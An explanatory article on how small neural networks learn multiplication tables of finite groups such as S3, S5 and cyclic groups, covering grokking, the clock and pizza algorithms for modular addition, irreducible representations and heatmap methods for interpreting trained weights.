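# How small neural networks learn group composition, and what their learned structure shows about generalisation

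## What is the group composition task, and why study it?

In the group composition task, a neural network receives two elements, a and b, of a finite group (a set with a rule for combining any two of its members) and has to predict their product ab. Researchers train the network on some cells of the group's multiplication table and test it on the rest. Networks trained this way often memorise the training cells first and learn the general rule only much later, which is one reason to study the task. Another is that mathematicians understand finite groups very well, so the task is a good test of whether people can work out from a network's internal numbers what rule it has learned.

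### A group of six elements

The rule that makes a set a group must meet three conditions. It must be associative, so (ab)c = a(bc). There must be an identity element e that leaves every element a unchanged, so ae = ea = a. Every element a must also have an inverse a⁻¹ that undoes it, so aa⁻¹ = a⁻¹a = e.

S3 is the group of all six rearrangements of three objects. In the usual notation, (12) swaps 1 and 2, while (123) sends 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1. The product ab means "do b, then a". To find (12)(13), we can follow each object in turn. (13) sends 1 to 3, and (12) leaves it there. (13) leaves 2 in place, and (12) sends it to 1. (13) sends 3 to 1, and (12) sends it on to 2. The result is (132). The table below gives every product ab, with a down the side and b along the top.

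| a \ b | e | (123) | (132) | (12) | (13) | (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | e | (123) | (132) | (12) | (13) | (23) |
| **(123)** | (123) | (132) | e | (13) | (23) | (12) |
| **(132)** | (132) | e | (123) | (23) | (12) | (13) |
| **(12)** | (12) | (23) | (13) | e | (132) | (123) |
| **(13)** | (13) | (12) | (23) | (123) | e | (132) |
| **(23)** | (23) | (13) | (12) | (132) | (123) | e |

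Each element appears exactly once in every row and every column of the group's multiplication table. The order of the factors matters in S3, where (12)(13) is (132) but (13)(12) is (123). A group is commutative, or abelian, if ab always equals ba, and S3 is the smallest non-abelian group.

A subgroup is a subset of a group that is itself a group under the same operation. S3 has four subgroups besides {e} and itself: A3 = {e, (123), (132)}, and three with one swap each, {e, (12)}, {e, (13)} and {e, (23)}.

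Multiplying every element of a subgroup H by one fixed element g gives a coset. It is a left coset, gH, if g stands on the left, and a right coset, Hg, if g stands on the right. For H = {e, (12)} the cosets are:

- left: {e, (12)}, {(13), (123)}, {(23), (132)}
- right: {e, (12)}, {(13), (132)}, {(23), (123)}

Both lists divide the group into three pairs, but the pairings differ. H consists of the permutations that leave 3 in place. Each left coset of H therefore contains the permutations that send 3 to the same place; for example, (13) and (123) both send it to 1. Each right coset contains the permutations that send the same object to place 3; for example, (13) and (132) both send 1 there. A coset is thus a partial description of a permutation, and a few such descriptions together identify the permutation.

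For A3, the left and right cosets agree. Mathematicians call such a subgroup normal. One coset holds e and the two three-way cycles, and the other holds the three swaps. These cosets combine as even and odd numbers do under addition, so the product of two swaps is always in A3. The cosets of a and b therefore determine the coset of ab.

The subgroup {e, (12)} is not normal, but subgroups like it still satisfy a weaker relation, which involves their conjugates. A conjugate of H is a subgroup of the form gHg⁻¹. With g = (13), the product (13)(12)(13) is (23), so {e, (12)} and {e, (23)} are conjugate. Conjugating by (13) only swaps the names of objects 1 and 3. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, point out that H and gHg⁻¹ always share a coset, because gH is both a left coset of H and a right coset of gHg⁻¹. Here the shared coset is {(13), (123)},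 the permutations that send 3 to 1.

### Larger groups

The cyclic group C_n consists of the numbers 0 to n − 1, added like hours on a clock face, so 9 + 5 = 2 in C_12. Cyclic groups are commutative. The dihedral group D_n consists of the 2n symmetries of a regular n-sided polygon: n rotations and n reflections. D_3 is the same group as S_3, because the symmetries of a triangle rearrange its corners in all six possible ways.

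S5, the group of permutations (rearrangements) of five objects, is the main group used to train networks in this literature. It has 120 elements, so its table has 14,400 cells. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, chose it partly because of Cayley's theorem, which states that every group has an exact copy inside some group of permutations.

### Elements as matrices

A representation ρ assigns an invertible matrix ρ(g) to each group element g so that ρ(ab) = ρ(a)ρ(b). Composing two elements then becomes matrix multiplication, which matters for neural networks because they are largely built from matrix arithmetic.

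The obvious representation of S3 uses 3 × 3 matrices that shuffle the coordinates of a vector. It splits into two smaller representations. The first acts on the line of vectors with three equal coordinates, (x, x, x). Every shuffle leaves these vectors unchanged, so each group element acts as the number 1. This is the trivial representation. The second acts on the plane of vectors whose coordinates add up to zero, where the six elements act as the six symmetries of an equilateral triangle, by 2 × 2 matrices. A 120° rotation moves every line in the plane, so this representation can't be split further, which makes it an irreducible representation, or irrep.

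S3 has one further irrep, the sign. It assigns +1 to permutations built from an even number of swaps and −1 to those built from an odd number. One can build the same permutation from swaps in many ways, but never from an odd number in one way and an even number in another. With corner 1 of the triangle at the point (1, 0) and corners 2 and 3 following anticlockwise, the two non-trivial irreps look like this:

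| Element | Sign | 2 × 2 matrix, by rows | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| e | 1 | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 2 |
| (123) | 1 | (−½, −√3/2), (√3/2, −½) | −1 |
| (132) | 1 | (−½, √3/2), (−√3/2, −½) | −1 |
| (12) | −1 | (−½, √3/2), (√3/2, ½) | 0 |
| (13) | −1 | (−½, −√3/2), (−√3/2, ½) | 0 |
| (23) | −1 | (1, 0), (0, −1) | 0 |

Multiplying the matrix for (12) by the matrix for (13) gives the matrix for (132), in agreement with the multiplication table.

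The last column is the character of the two-dimensional irrep. The character of a representation assigns to each group element the trace of its matrix (the sum of the diagonal entries). It takes the same value on conjugate elements, so the three swaps share a value. That value is never greater than the dimension of the representation, and equals it only when the matrix is the identity.

A representation is faithful if it gives different elements different matrices. The two-dimensional irrep of S3 is faithful, but the sign irrep is not. A network that represented permutations only by their sign could distinguish (12)(13) from the swaps, but not from the other two non-swaps. Several unfaithful irreps can be faithful as a set. In C_6, one irrep records whether a number is odd and another records its remainder after division by three, so together they distinguish all six numbers.

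The dimensions of a group's irreps obey a strict rule: their squares add up to the number of elements. For S3 that is 1² + 1² + 2² = 6. The reason for the squares is that an irrep of dimension d has d² matrix entries, each of which is a function on the group. Taken over all the irreps, these functions form a complete set of building blocks for every possible function on the group. The part that one irrep's entries span is its irrep subspace. On a cyclic group the building blocks are the sines and cosines of Fourier analysis, so an irrep plays the part that a frequency plays there. (The rule about squares assumes complex numbers. Every irrep of S3 and S5 has a version with real entries, so nothing changes for them; for most cyclic groups, the one-dimensional complex irreps pair up into real 2 × 2 rotations.)

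S5 has seven irreps, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The squares of these dimensions sum to 120, the number of permutations in S5. Durham University's *Character theory* gives the characters of these irreps. Each column below covers all permutations of one shape, and the second row shows how many there are.

| Irrep | e | (12) | (12)(34) | (123) | (123)(45) | (1234) | (12345) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
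| *number of elements* | 1 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 24 |
| trivial | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| sign | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| standard | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| standard × sign | 4 | −2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| first 5-dimensional | 5 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| second 5-dimensional | 5 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 6-dimensional | 6 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

As in S3, the standard irrep comes from permuting the coordinates, of which there are now five, and removing the line where they are all equal. Its character at a permutation is the number of objects the permutation leaves in place, minus one. In each of the five rows below "sign", the character equals the irrep's dimension only at the identity, so all five irreps are faithful.

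### The network

The usual network has one hidden layer, a design that later studies of S5 copied from Chughtai and colleagues. Each input is one-hot, so element number 37 enters as a list of 120 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 in position 37. The left element a and the right element b pass through separate embeddings, tables that turn each element into a vector of 256 learned numbers. Separate tables make sense because ab and ba can differ. The two vectors feed a layer of 128 neurons. Each neuron applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged. A last matrix turns the 128 results into 120 logits, one score for each possible answer, and the network predicts the answer with the highest score.

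Nothing nonlinear happens between the embeddings and the neurons. As Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, point out, the two steps therefore collapse into one, and the whole network reduces to a short formula:

logit(c) = sum over neurons of output weight(c) × ReLU(left(a) + right(b))

Wu and colleagues add a constant for each c. A neuron consists of three lists of 120 numbers, one indexed by a, one by b and one by the answer c. Its pre-activation is the sum left(a) + right(b).

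For example, suppose a neuron for S3 has left(a) = 1 for a = (12) and −1 for every other element, and right(b) = 1 for b = (13) and −1 otherwise. Its pre-activation is 2 for the pair (12), (13) and at most 0 for every other pair. If its output weight is positive for (132) and 0 for every other element, the neuron gets one cell of the table right and contributes nothing to the rest. Thirty-six such neurons would store the whole S3 table. S5 would need 14,400, but the standard network has 128, so any solution to the full S5 table has to make each neuron useful in many cells.

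The ReLU is essential. Without it, the logit for c would be a number depending on a and c plus a number depending on b and c. Each element occurs once in each row and column, so the sum of the correct answers' logits over the whole table uses each of these numbers exactly once. Replacing each correct answer ab with abk, for some fixed k other than e, makes every answer wrong but leaves the total unchanged, for the same reason. The correct answers therefore cannot have higher logits than the wrong ones in every cell. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*, prove a matching result for networks that have to output the encoded product itself.

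Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is the average of −log p over the training pairs, where p is the probability the network gives to the correct answer. Guessing evenly among 120 answers gives a loss of about 4.8. Weight decay also pulls every weight towards zero, so weights stay large only if they keep lowering the loss. Chughtai and colleagues trained on a random 40% of the table, 5,760 cells for S5, for 250,000 passes through the training data. The other 8,640 cells were the held-out pairs. Every element in those pairs also appeared in training, on the left in about 48 cells and on the right in about as many.

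Theoretical papers often change this setup. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) square the pre-activation instead of applying a ReLU, which simplifies the mathematics, and train on the complete table. Their theorems describe the structure that training produces and do not cover generalisation to held-out pairs.

### Arbitrary labels

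The network's inputs don't include the rules of a group, such as associativity, or facts about particular elements, such as that e is the identity or that element 37 is a swap. The position of the 1 in a one-hot list is an arbitrary name for an element, and any two different names are equally far apart. Shuffling all 120 names before training would leave the task exactly as hard.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) point out in *Grokking* that multiplying the non-zero numbers modulo a prime p produces the same table as adding numbers modulo p − 1, after renaming the elements. These are therefore the same task for a network that is given only labels, although a person would call them different problems.

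The task has been compared to a Sudoku. Suppose the cell (12)(13) is missing from the table of S3, and three other cells are visible: (12)(132) = (13), (12)(12) = e and e(132) = (132). Then (12)(13) = (12)(12)(132) = e(132) = (132). This deduction uses associativity, which the network does not have as an axiom. The training data alone would allow any element in the missing cell. If the network fills it correctly, something about the architecture and the training must have favoured a rule consistent with the group's structure.

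### The discovery of grokking

Power and colleagues, then at OpenAI, were the first to report that networks can fill in such tables, and that they do so late in training. They used a small transformer (the type of network behind chatbots) with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, and trained it on tables for modular arithmetic and for S5. Their best-known run learned division modulo 97 from half the table. Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the other half barely improved until about 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only near a million. They used the term grokking for generalisation to held-out pairs that arrives long after the network fits the training pairs perfectly.

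The delay depends strongly on the amount of training data. For S5, when the training set was around 25 to 30% of the table, removing a further 1% of the data lengthened the median time to generalisation by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets the two accuracy curves tended to rise together, so a long delay is typical of networks that have barely enough examples. A network may also never generalise. For x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network only memorised its training examples, even when they made up 95% of the table.

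Power and colleagues tried several training changes on S5 and found that weight decay helped most, more than halving the data needed compared with most of the others. Weight decay cannot be the whole cause of grokking, because grokking also occurred in the division run, which used none. Researchers are still studying what the network does during the delay.

They also plotted the output weights of a network trained on S5. The 120 permutations fell into clusters, each a coset of a ten-element subgroup or of one of its conjugates, though nobody had given the network any information about subgroups. When Chughtai and colleagues trained the one-hidden-layer network on S5 from 50 random starting points, it also grokked, with the same early memorisation and late jump.

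### Why interpretability researchers chose this task

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer a trained network into a procedure that a person can follow. For most behaviour of interest, there is no single correct way of behaving to compare the network with. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of a chat model that refuses a request, and calls algebra "a cleaner laboratory".

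The task is a clean one to study partly because it is small. A researcher can run an S5 network on all 14,400 pairs, record all 120 logits each time, and check a theory of how the network works against all 1.7 million numbers. Wu and colleagues note that real-world settings have far too many inputs to enumerate. The subgroups and irreps of S5 are also all known, so a researcher can check whether a pattern in the weights matches one of them. *Can small transformers learn the language of Coxeter groups?* (2026) makes the general point that algorithmic tasks suit this work because researchers can check a proposed circuit, meaning a part of the network that carries out one step of the computation, against a known algorithm.

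A perfect score is little evidence of how a network computes its answers. Levine stresses that several algorithms can fit the same training data equally well, and that training produces one of them without showing which. An explanation therefore needs evidence from inside the network, such as a test showing that the answers become wrong when the part said to compute them is deleted.

The task's clean setup also limits how widely the results apply. *A Toy Model of Universality* leaves open whether its findings hold for larger models doing practical work. Group theory gives researchers many candidate structures to look for here, but in most realistic cases nobody could say in advance what the right internal structure would look like. Even with these candidates, researchers have disagreed about how the networks work. Stander and colleagues repeated the S5 experiment of Chughtai and colleagues,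 but explained the same kind of network using cosets rather than matrix multiplication. They concluded that confident interpretation is very difficult even in a setting this simple.

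## How do networks learn addition on a clock?

Composition in a cyclic group, the clock-face addition of the previous section, is also called modular addition. The sum of two numbers modulo p is the remainder after dividing their ordinary sum by p. Researchers understood this case of the group composition task before any other. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how a small transformer adds numbers modulo 113. The transformer places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding their angles.

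### From numbers to angles

For addition modulo p, each whole number k, called the frequency, gives a way to place the numbers on a circle. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, so its coordinates are cos(wa) and sin(wa). With k = 1, the numbers run around the circle in their usual order. With k = 2 and p = 7, adding 1 moves a number two sevenths of a turn, so the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Frequencies k and p − k give mirror images of the same arrangement, so p = 7 has only three different non-zero frequencies.

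The algorithm that Nanda and colleagues describe has three steps:

1. Look up cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb) in the embedding, for a few frequencies.
2. Combine them into the cosine and sine of w(a + b), using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. Give each possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), and add up the scores from the different frequencies.

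The score is 1 when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns. Sums larger than p need no special treatment, since a full turn leads back to the same point.

Step 3 is easy for a network because the score equals cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), where cos(wc) and sin(wc) are fixed numbers that can serve as output weights. Step 2 is harder because it multiplies a number that depends on a by a number that depends on b, and a neuron's pre-activation only adds two such numbers.

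### Turning a sum into a product

The nonlinearity makes multiplication possible. Suppose that neurons square their pre-activations, and that one neuron receives x + y and another x − y. Subtracting the second result from the first gives

(x + y)² − (x − y)² = 4xy,

which is exactly four times the product. Take 2 + 4 modulo 7 with k = 1. The two cosines are −0.223 and −0.901. The square of their sum is 1.262 and the square of their difference is 0.460, and a quarter of the gap is 0.200, the product of the cosines. Another pair of neurons gives −0.423 for the product of the sines. Then 0.200 + 0.423 = 0.623, which is the cosine for the number 6.

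A ReLU gives only an approximate product. ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, and |x|, like x², is the same for x and −x. The difference |x + y| − |x − y| is twice the smaller of |x| and |y|, with a plus sign if x and y have the same sign and a minus sign otherwise. It therefore has the same sign as xy and roughly the right size, and a network with many neurons can average out much of the error.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, tested which part of the ReLU matters. They trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23, then replaced the ReLU with other functions without retraining. Accuracy stayed perfect with |x|, x² and x⁴, but x and x³, which change sign when x does, reduced it to about 4%, no better than guessing among 23 answers.

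### Why several frequencies help

The table shows the scores for p = 7. Each column gives the distance between a candidate answer and the right one.

| Frequency | Right answer | 1 away | 2 away | 3 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1 | 0.623 | −0.223 | −0.901 |
| k = 2 | 1 | −0.223 | −0.901 | 0.623 |
| k = 3 | 1 | −0.901 | 0.623 | −0.223 |
| all three | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single frequency gives the right answer the highest score, 1 against 0.623 for the nearest wrong answers. But the gap shrinks quickly as p grows. For p = 113, the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, so a small error elsewhere in the computation could change the prediction. A low loss also requires a wide gap between the correct answer's logit and the others. To get a gap of 10 from a single frequency, the network would have to multiply the wave by about 6,500, and weight decay penalises the large weights this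 requires.

Each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order, so a wrong answer that is close to the right one on one circle is further away on another. Only the right answer scores 1 at every frequency. For p = 7, adding the waves for all three frequencies gives a gap of 3.5, about three times the gap from tripling the k = 1 wave.

### Evidence from a trained transformer

Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons on 30% of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. It used five of the 56 available frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. (Other runs settle on other frequencies, for reasons that belong to the theory of training.)

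The matrix that turns the neurons' outputs into logits consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder had less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Nanda and colleagues could also read the identities of step 2 from the neurons. The combination of neurons that feeds the cosine pattern for frequency 14 was 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), plus small terms. The exact identity has equal coefficients. A sum of five waves of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variance in all 1.4 million logits.

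Deleting parts of the computation showed that the network's accuracy depends on the waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Removing the ten patterns from the neurons' outputs raised the loss to 5.27, which is higher than the loss from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

### Weights from a formula

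Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, showed that no training is necessary to obtain such a network, because a formula gives weights that work. His network has one hidden layer and squares its pre-activations. Each neuron has a frequency and three phases, which shift its waves along:

- left(a) = cos(wa + φ₁)
- right(b) = cos(wb + φ₂)
- output weight(c) = cos(wc + φ₃), with φ₃ = φ₁ + φ₂

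Squaring left(a) + right(b) produces waves in a + b, a − b, 2a and 2b. Multiplying these by the output weight gives a wave in a + b − c, whose phase is φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ = 0, and several other waves with nonzero phases. Gromov draws φ₁ and φ₂ at random for each neuron, so over many neurons the other waves cancel, while the waves in a + b − c line up and reinforce each other. Adding neurons improves the cancellation and so raises accuracy.

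Gromov also trained networks of this kind on addition modulo 97. In the trained weights, φ₁ + φ₂ − φ₃ clustered closely around zero, as the formula requires. Training also adjusted the phases so that the unwanted waves cancelled better than with random phases.

The formula extends to tasks such as a² + b² modulo p, with a² and b² in place of a and b. *Grokking Modular Polynomials* (2024) extends it to sums of more than two numbers. The same approach works for multiplication modulo a prime if each non-zero number is written as a power of one fixed number, because multiplying the numbers then means adding their exponents. When the numbers are in their usual order, networks trained on multiplication seem to use all frequencies at once. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the order, not to a different algorithm.

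If the network has to treat both inputs alike, then φ₁ = φ₂ in the formula. The wave in 2a − c then has phase 2φ₁ − φ₃ = 0, so it no longer cancels. He and colleagues prove that if such a network squares its pre-activations, uses all frequencies equally and spreads its phases evenly, then for two different inputs its logits have a peak at a + b and two false peaks half as high, at 2a and 2b. For 2 + 4 modulo 7, the false peaks are at 4 and 1, and the highest peak is still at the right answer, 6.

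### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that networks learn more than one algorithm for this task. They named the algorithm found by Nanda and colleagues the clock, and the one they discovered themselves the pizza. They compared two transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, the mechanism that sets how much each input contributes to the next step. The other had constant attention, so it added the embeddings of a and b before they reached the neurons.

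The pizza algorithm uses the midpoint of the two points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies on the line joining 2 and 8, and so does the midpoint of 6 and 10. Both pairs add up to 4. Every other pair with that sum also has its midpoint on this line, so the line identifies the answer. It doesn't matter which side of the centre the midpoint falls on, and absolute values can remove that information. Zhong and colleagues use the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t, with t = w(a + b)/2, to get from the midpoint to the cosine of w(a + b).

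The method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, though the sums are 8 and 10. In general, the score is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on the difference between the inputs. Several frequencies compensate for this weakness. For p = 7 and a − b = 3, the factor is only 0.223 at k = 1, but it is 0.901 at k = 2 and 0.623 at k = 3.

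This factor is the basis of a test called distance irrelevance. For each difference a − b, Zhong and colleagues take the standard deviation of the correct answer's logit over all pairs with that difference. They then divide the average of these values by the logit's standard deviation over all pairs. A low result means the logit depends mostly on a − b, as expected from the pizza algorithm. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary attention scored 0.85.

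With the embeddings reduced to a single circle, the network with constant attention got only 32.8% of sums right, and failed at particular values of a − b. With three circles it reached 91.4%, while the network with ordinary attention got every sum right.

A good fit to the clock or pizza formula is weaker evidence of which method a network uses. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) found that artificial clock logits explain 81% of the variance in artificial pizza logits, and vice versa. Distance irrelevance separates the two methods, and the paper's networks for addition modulo 31 scored between 0.976 and 0.990, well on the clock side.

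Only about a third of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had circular embeddings. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are separate algorithms. They trained 703 networks of each of four designs on addition modulo 59, and grouped the neurons in each network by frequency. In a clock, the signals that reach the neurons should already lie on a circle, with one point for each sum. They instead found the filled disc of midpoints that characterises the pizza, even in the network that Zhong and colleagues had published as their example of a clock. Two dimensions accounted for over 99% of the variance in that network. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise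 in practice.

In their view, distance irrelevance mainly measures whether φ₁ and φ₂ are equal. Networks that start by adding the two embeddings have equal phases and depend strongly on a − b. Networks that give each input its own weights, like the standard network for S5, can have different phases, and they depend on a − b much less. Gromov's formula supports this, since its independent phases cancel the waves that depend on a − b.

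Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues still found small but statistically significant differences between the two kinds of attention, and some neurons in networks with ordinary attention did receive a wave in a + b. The evidence therefore suggests that the networks differ in degree rather than learning two distinct algorithms.

### Approximate cosets

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) describes all these networks in terms of cosets. It starts from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that a number from 0 to 90 is determined by its remainders after division by 7 and by 13, because 7 × 13 = 91 and 7 and 13 have no common factor. If the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. The numbers that share a remainder form a coset, and 10 is the only number in both cosets. One can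 therefore add modulo 91 by adding the remainders separately and then finding the number that fits both.

A neuron can track cosets exactly if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. For addition modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it has the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on. This cannot happen for a prime modulus such as 67, because the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group. The wave is still positive on a set of numbers that lie close together on the neuron's circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. It consists of a number c and the numbers within a few steps of size d on either side. If the frequency k shares no factor with the modulus, d is the number for which kd leaves remainder 1 when divided by the modulus.

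For p = 7, suppose the right answer is 0. The numbers with positive scores at each frequency are:

- k = 1, step 1: {6, 0, 1}
- k = 2, step 4: {3, 0, 4}
- k = 3, step 5: {2, 0, 5}

Only 0 is in all three sets. So adding the scores has much the same effect as finding the overlap of several cosets, which is why McCracken and colleagues call the algorithm an approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

They tested it on fully connected networks and on transformers with constant and ordinary attention, each with one to four layers. They varied the learning rate and weight decay widely and trained ten networks at each setting. When they replaced the neurons with fitted waves, all ten networks kept perfect accuracy over large parts of this range. In the transformers, the layers after the first also needed waves in a + b.

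McCracken and colleagues also predict how many frequencies a network needs. They assume that a network uses m random frequencies with equal strength, and estimate when the right answer will lead every rival by more than δm with probability at least ρ. The condition is

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1),

where n is the modulus. For a lead of about 0.16m with a probability of one half, this becomes m > ln n. That gives 4.7 for n = 113, where Nanda and colleagues found five frequencies. Doubling the modulus adds only 0.7.

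The derivation relies on rough approximations, but the number of frequencies in trained networks grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus, for moduli up to several thousand. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, however, learn about n/2 frequencies. Adding an embedding or more layers reduces this to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why.

The finding that neurons respond to approximate cosets mostly restates that they have learned waves, because any wave is positive on such a set, as noted in the proof. A modulus with exact cosets provides a better test. McCracken and colleagues trained 5,000 networks for addition modulo 66, and all the designs tended to learn frequencies that match exact cosets. But the networks often learned only one such frequency, alongside others that match no exact coset, so the ordinary Chinese remainder theorem does not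 describe what they compute.

*Interpreting deep neural networks trained on elementary p groups reveals algorithmic structure* (McCracken, Hilgert and colleagues, 2026) reports a multidimensional version of the theorem in networks trained on elementary p-groups. The elements of these groups are lists of numbers added modulo a prime.

### Matrices or characters?

Chughtai and colleagues interpret Nanda and colleagues' algorithm as a special case of a method for all groups, in which the network multiplies the matrices of an irrep and scores the result by its character. On a cyclic group, the matrix for a is a rotation by the angle wa, with entries cos(wa) and sin(wa), up to sign. The character of abc⁻¹ is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the score from step 3.

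The match is exact, but it can't show whether a network uses the full matrices of an irrep or only their characters. Over the complex numbers, every irrep of a cyclic group is one-dimensional. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes these irreps as χₖ(x) = ω^(kx), where ω = e^(2πi/p). The trace of a 1 × 1 matrix is its only entry, so the irrep and its character are the same function. The irrep subspace contains only multiples of that function, and shifting the input multiplies it by a constant, because χₖ(x + c) = χₖ(c)χₖ(x). Weights that form a wave of frequency k therefore fit both accounts equally well.

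The two accounts can differ only for non-abelian groups, because only these have larger irreps. The two-dimensional irrep of S3, for example, has a different matrix for each of the three swaps, but its character has the same value for all three. The standard irrep of S5 has 16 matrix entries but only one character.

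## How do heatmaps and weight measurements reveal what was learned?

Researchers have to look for structure in an S5 network's weights and activations to find out whether it uses matrices, characters or something else. The neurons' lists of weights alone hold about 46,000 numbers. Researchers draw such numbers as heatmaps and measure how closely each list fits an irrep or the cosets of a subgroup. These methods can find patterns, but researchers need to experiment on the network to test whether its answers depend on them.

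### Sorting a heatmap

A heatmap of a group network is a grid with a row for each left element a and a column for each right element b. Each cell's colour shows one number for that pair, such as a neuron's output or the logit of one fixed answer. The logits for each possible answer have their own heatmap.

The order of the rows and columns is arbitrary, but it has a large effect on what a person can see. Suppose a neuron for S3 is active exactly when ab leaves object 1 in place, which means that ab is e or (23). With the elements in the order of the multiplication table, its heatmap looks like this:

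| a \ b | e | (123) | (132) | (12) | (13) | (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | ■ | · | · | · | · | ■ |
| **(123)** | · | · | ■ | · | ■ | · |
| **(132)** | · | ■ | · | ■ | · | · |
| **(12)** | · | ■ | · | ■ | · | · |
| **(13)** | · | · | ■ | · | ■ | · |
| **(23)** | ■ | · | · | · | · | ■ |

The product leaves 1 in place if b sends 1 somewhere and a sends it back. It therefore helps to sort the columns by where b sends 1, and the rows by which object a sends to 1. The columns then fall into left cosets of {e, (23)} and the rows into right cosets:

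| a \ b | e | (23) | (12) | (123) | (13) | (132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **e** | ■ | ■ | · | · | · | · |
| **(23)** | ■ | ■ | · | · | · | · |
| **(12)** | · | · | ■ | ■ | · | · |
| **(132)** | · | · | ■ | ■ | · | · |
| **(13)** | · | · | · | · | ■ | ■ |
| **(123)** | · | · | · | · | ■ | ■ |

Both grids contain the same numbers. The rows and columns need different orders because the left and right cosets differ, and sorting the rows by left cosets would break up two of the three blocks. In S5 the same rule makes one cell in five active. When the 120 elements are in an arbitrary order, the active cells look randomly scattered, but after sorting they form five solid squares of 24 by 24 cells.

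In trained networks, the easiest neurons to read this way are those that respond to sign. Chughtai and colleagues found seven in their main S5 network, each active at a constant strength for one combination of signs, such as even a and odd b. If the rows and columns list the even permutations first, such a neuron's activity fills one quarter of the grid.

Chughtai and colleagues also compared the heatmap of one logit with heatmaps of two characters, and the logit looked like a mixture of the two. To measure such resemblances, they put all 1.7 million logits in a single list and calculated its correlation with the character of abc⁻¹, where c is the candidate answer. They first subtracted the average logit for each input pair, because adding the same amount to every answer's logit does not change the prediction.

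Sorting a matrix to reveal its structure requires a guess about what that structure is. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, trained transformers to multiply numbers modulo 165. These numbers don't form a group under multiplication, since some of them, such as 5, have no inverse. The embedding matrix was hard to read with the numbers in their usual order. Chen and colleagues then sorted the numbers by the largest factor they share with 165, which gives eight classes that are each a group, and ordered each class to fit its group. This made periodic patterns visible. In the largest class, 8 of the 79 frequencies accounted for 97% of the variance in the embedding, and heatmaps of neurons had sharp edges at the boundaries between classes.

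Sivasankar (2026), in *Learned Structure Shows Up Earlier in the Task's Own Basis*, measured how much the order of the answers matters. He trained 60 transformers on multiplication modulo 59, 97 or 113, and averaged each hidden unit's activation over all inputs with the same answer. He calculated how closely the units agreed on a strongest frequency when the answers were in three kinds of order: successive powers of one fixed number, which fits the group; the usual number order; and random orders. In all 60 networks, agreement reached a fixed level earliest in training when the answers were in the order that fits the group. A weak signal can therefore mean that the researcher chose the wrong order, even if the network is already well organised.

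### Measuring the share of each irrep

Each of a neuron's three lists of weights is a function on the group, and therefore a sum of parts, one from each irrep subspace. For an irrep of dimension d with character χ, the following formula extracts its part of a function f:

P f = (d/|G|) Σ χ̄(g) L_g f

The sum runs over all group elements g, and |G| is the number of elements. L_g shifts f, so (L_g f)(x) = f(g⁻¹x). The bar stands for complex conjugation, which makes no difference for S3 and S5 because their characters are real. The formula adds up shifted copies of f, weighted by the character.

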